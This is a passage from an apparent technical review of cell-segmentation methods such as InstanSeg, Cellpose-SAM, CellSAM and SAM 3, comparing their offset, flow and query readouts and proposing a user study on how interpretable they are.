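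Goldsborough and colleagues argue that such a rule works poorly for touching, irregular cells and for neighbours of different sizes. Suppose a nucleus with a radius of 20 pixels touches one with a radius of 6. A pixel just inside the large nucleus might be 19 pixels from its own centre and 7 from the other. Its offset must move its vote almost a third of the way to its own centre before the vote is closer to that centre than to the small one. A pixel in the small nucleus would be closest to its own centre even with no offset.

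InstanSeg works as follows:

1. It predicts each pixel's distance to the edge of its cell and uses the peaks of this map as seeds.
2. It predicts a positional code for each pixel, adds the pixel's coordinates and subtracts the corresponding value at the seed.
3. It predicts additional numbers for each pixel, which may describe the cell's size, shape or orientation.
4. A small network with one hidden layer combines the results of steps 2 and 3 into a score for whether the pixel belongs to the seed's cell.
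5. The program merges masks that overlap heavily, since one cell may have several seeds, and gives each pixel to the cell with the highest score.

The seeds are still easy to plot, and so are the offsets when the model uses two positional numbers. The full version uses four, so its votes can lie outside the image plane. Even with two, moving a vote closer to its seed no longer guarantees a higher score, because the small network scores votes by a learned rule. Someone can correct an offset and run the network again, but can't predict the result by measuring distances.

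The ablation gives some idea of how much readability reduces performance. With four positional and four additional numbers, the average F1 score was 0.610 on six datasets combined. Reducing the positional numbers to two lowered the score by 0.006, and also removing the additional numbers lowered it by 0.020 in total. The paper uses its symbols for the two sets inconsistently, but only this reading leaves the smallest version with any positional numbers.

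None of these versions restores the Gaussian rule, so the ablation doesn't show how much the small network contributes. The closest comparison is with EmbedSeg, which uses that rule. With test-time averaging for both systems, InstanSeg scored 0.704 to EmbedSeg's 0.641 on one dataset, but the scores were nearly equal on another, at 0.566 and 0.560. EmbedSeg also has a different backbone, so even the larger gap may not come from the rule.

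Goldsborough and colleagues also compared InstanSeg with StarDist, Cellpose and HoVer-Net after training all of them from scratch on the same images. Without test-time averaging, InstanSeg had the best result on 11 of 12 scores. They used default settings for the other methods but had tuned InstanSeg on a separate dataset, and they acknowledge that this may have put the others at a disadvantage.

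*A novel channel invariant architecture for the segmentation of cells and nuclei* describes a later version with another learned stage at the input, which converts images with many colour channels into three channels before segmentation. If this stage removes the contrast between two cells, the offsets may be wrong, but a plot of them would not show that this stage was the cause.

### Flows and queries on the same images

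Archit and Pape's results also allow a rough comparison of flows, which Cellpose-SAM uses, with queries. CellSAM's detector is a modified DETR, and SAM 3 also finds objects with DETR-style queries. Cellpose-SAM's averages were 0.09 to 0.16 higher than CellSAM's and 0.09 to 0.28 higher than SAM 3's.

These gaps don't show that flows are better than queries, because the systems trained on different images. Cellpose-SAM trained on 22,826 microscope images with 3.34 million annotated cells and nuclei, CellSAM on ten microscopy datasets, and SAM 3 mostly on ordinary photographs. Some systems had also trained on other images from the collections used in the test. Archit and Pape observe that accuracy seems to rise with the amount of microscopy data in training.

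SAM 3's scores also depend heavily on the text prompt. On one collection of nuclei, it scored 0.366 with the prompt "cell", 0.509 with "bright spots" and almost zero with "nucleus". Part of its deficit must therefore come from failing to identify which objects the prompt refers to, rather than from failing to separate neighbouring objects.

Haraldsson and Widengård compared Cellpose-SAM with CellSAM on 18 datasets that neither had used in training. Cellpose-SAM did better on average, and its lead was clearest when they required a very close match with the true outline. CellSAM was slightly ahead on fluorescence images. They attribute Cellpose-SAM's lead to its flows, which they say handle touching cells better. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't score touching cells separately or swap the two models' readouts. CellSAM also had no training on one of the four types of microscopy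 in the comparison.

The InstanSeg comparison includes HoVer-Net, which predicts centre offsets, but no method that uses queries. All three comparisons use microscope images, in which most objects are compact and of the same kind, so the results may not hold for street scenes. A fair test would attach both readouts to the same encoder, train them on the same images and count how often each merges touching objects.

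### Whether people can use the intermediate results

None of the work on offsets, tags, queries or probes discussed so far measured how well people can predict or diagnose errors from them. Haraldsson and Widengård, who know the system, used flow maps to explain particular failures, but they chose the images and in most cases had the correct masks. A biologist with a new image doesn't know where the errors are, and the vote plot for a slide with thousands of cells may be too crowded to help.

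A user study could show people images and masks, some with merged cells. One group would see only these, and other groups would also see vote plots, tag plots, attention maps or probe scores. Participants would mark the masks they distrust, identify the type of error and predict how a given edit would change the result. The first group provides a baseline, since people may notice most merged cells just by looking at the image.

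Offsets should make the effects of edits easier to predict, since a simple calculation gives the answer. It is less clear whether they would help people find errors, because a tidy cluster of wrong votes could make people more confident in a wrong mask.
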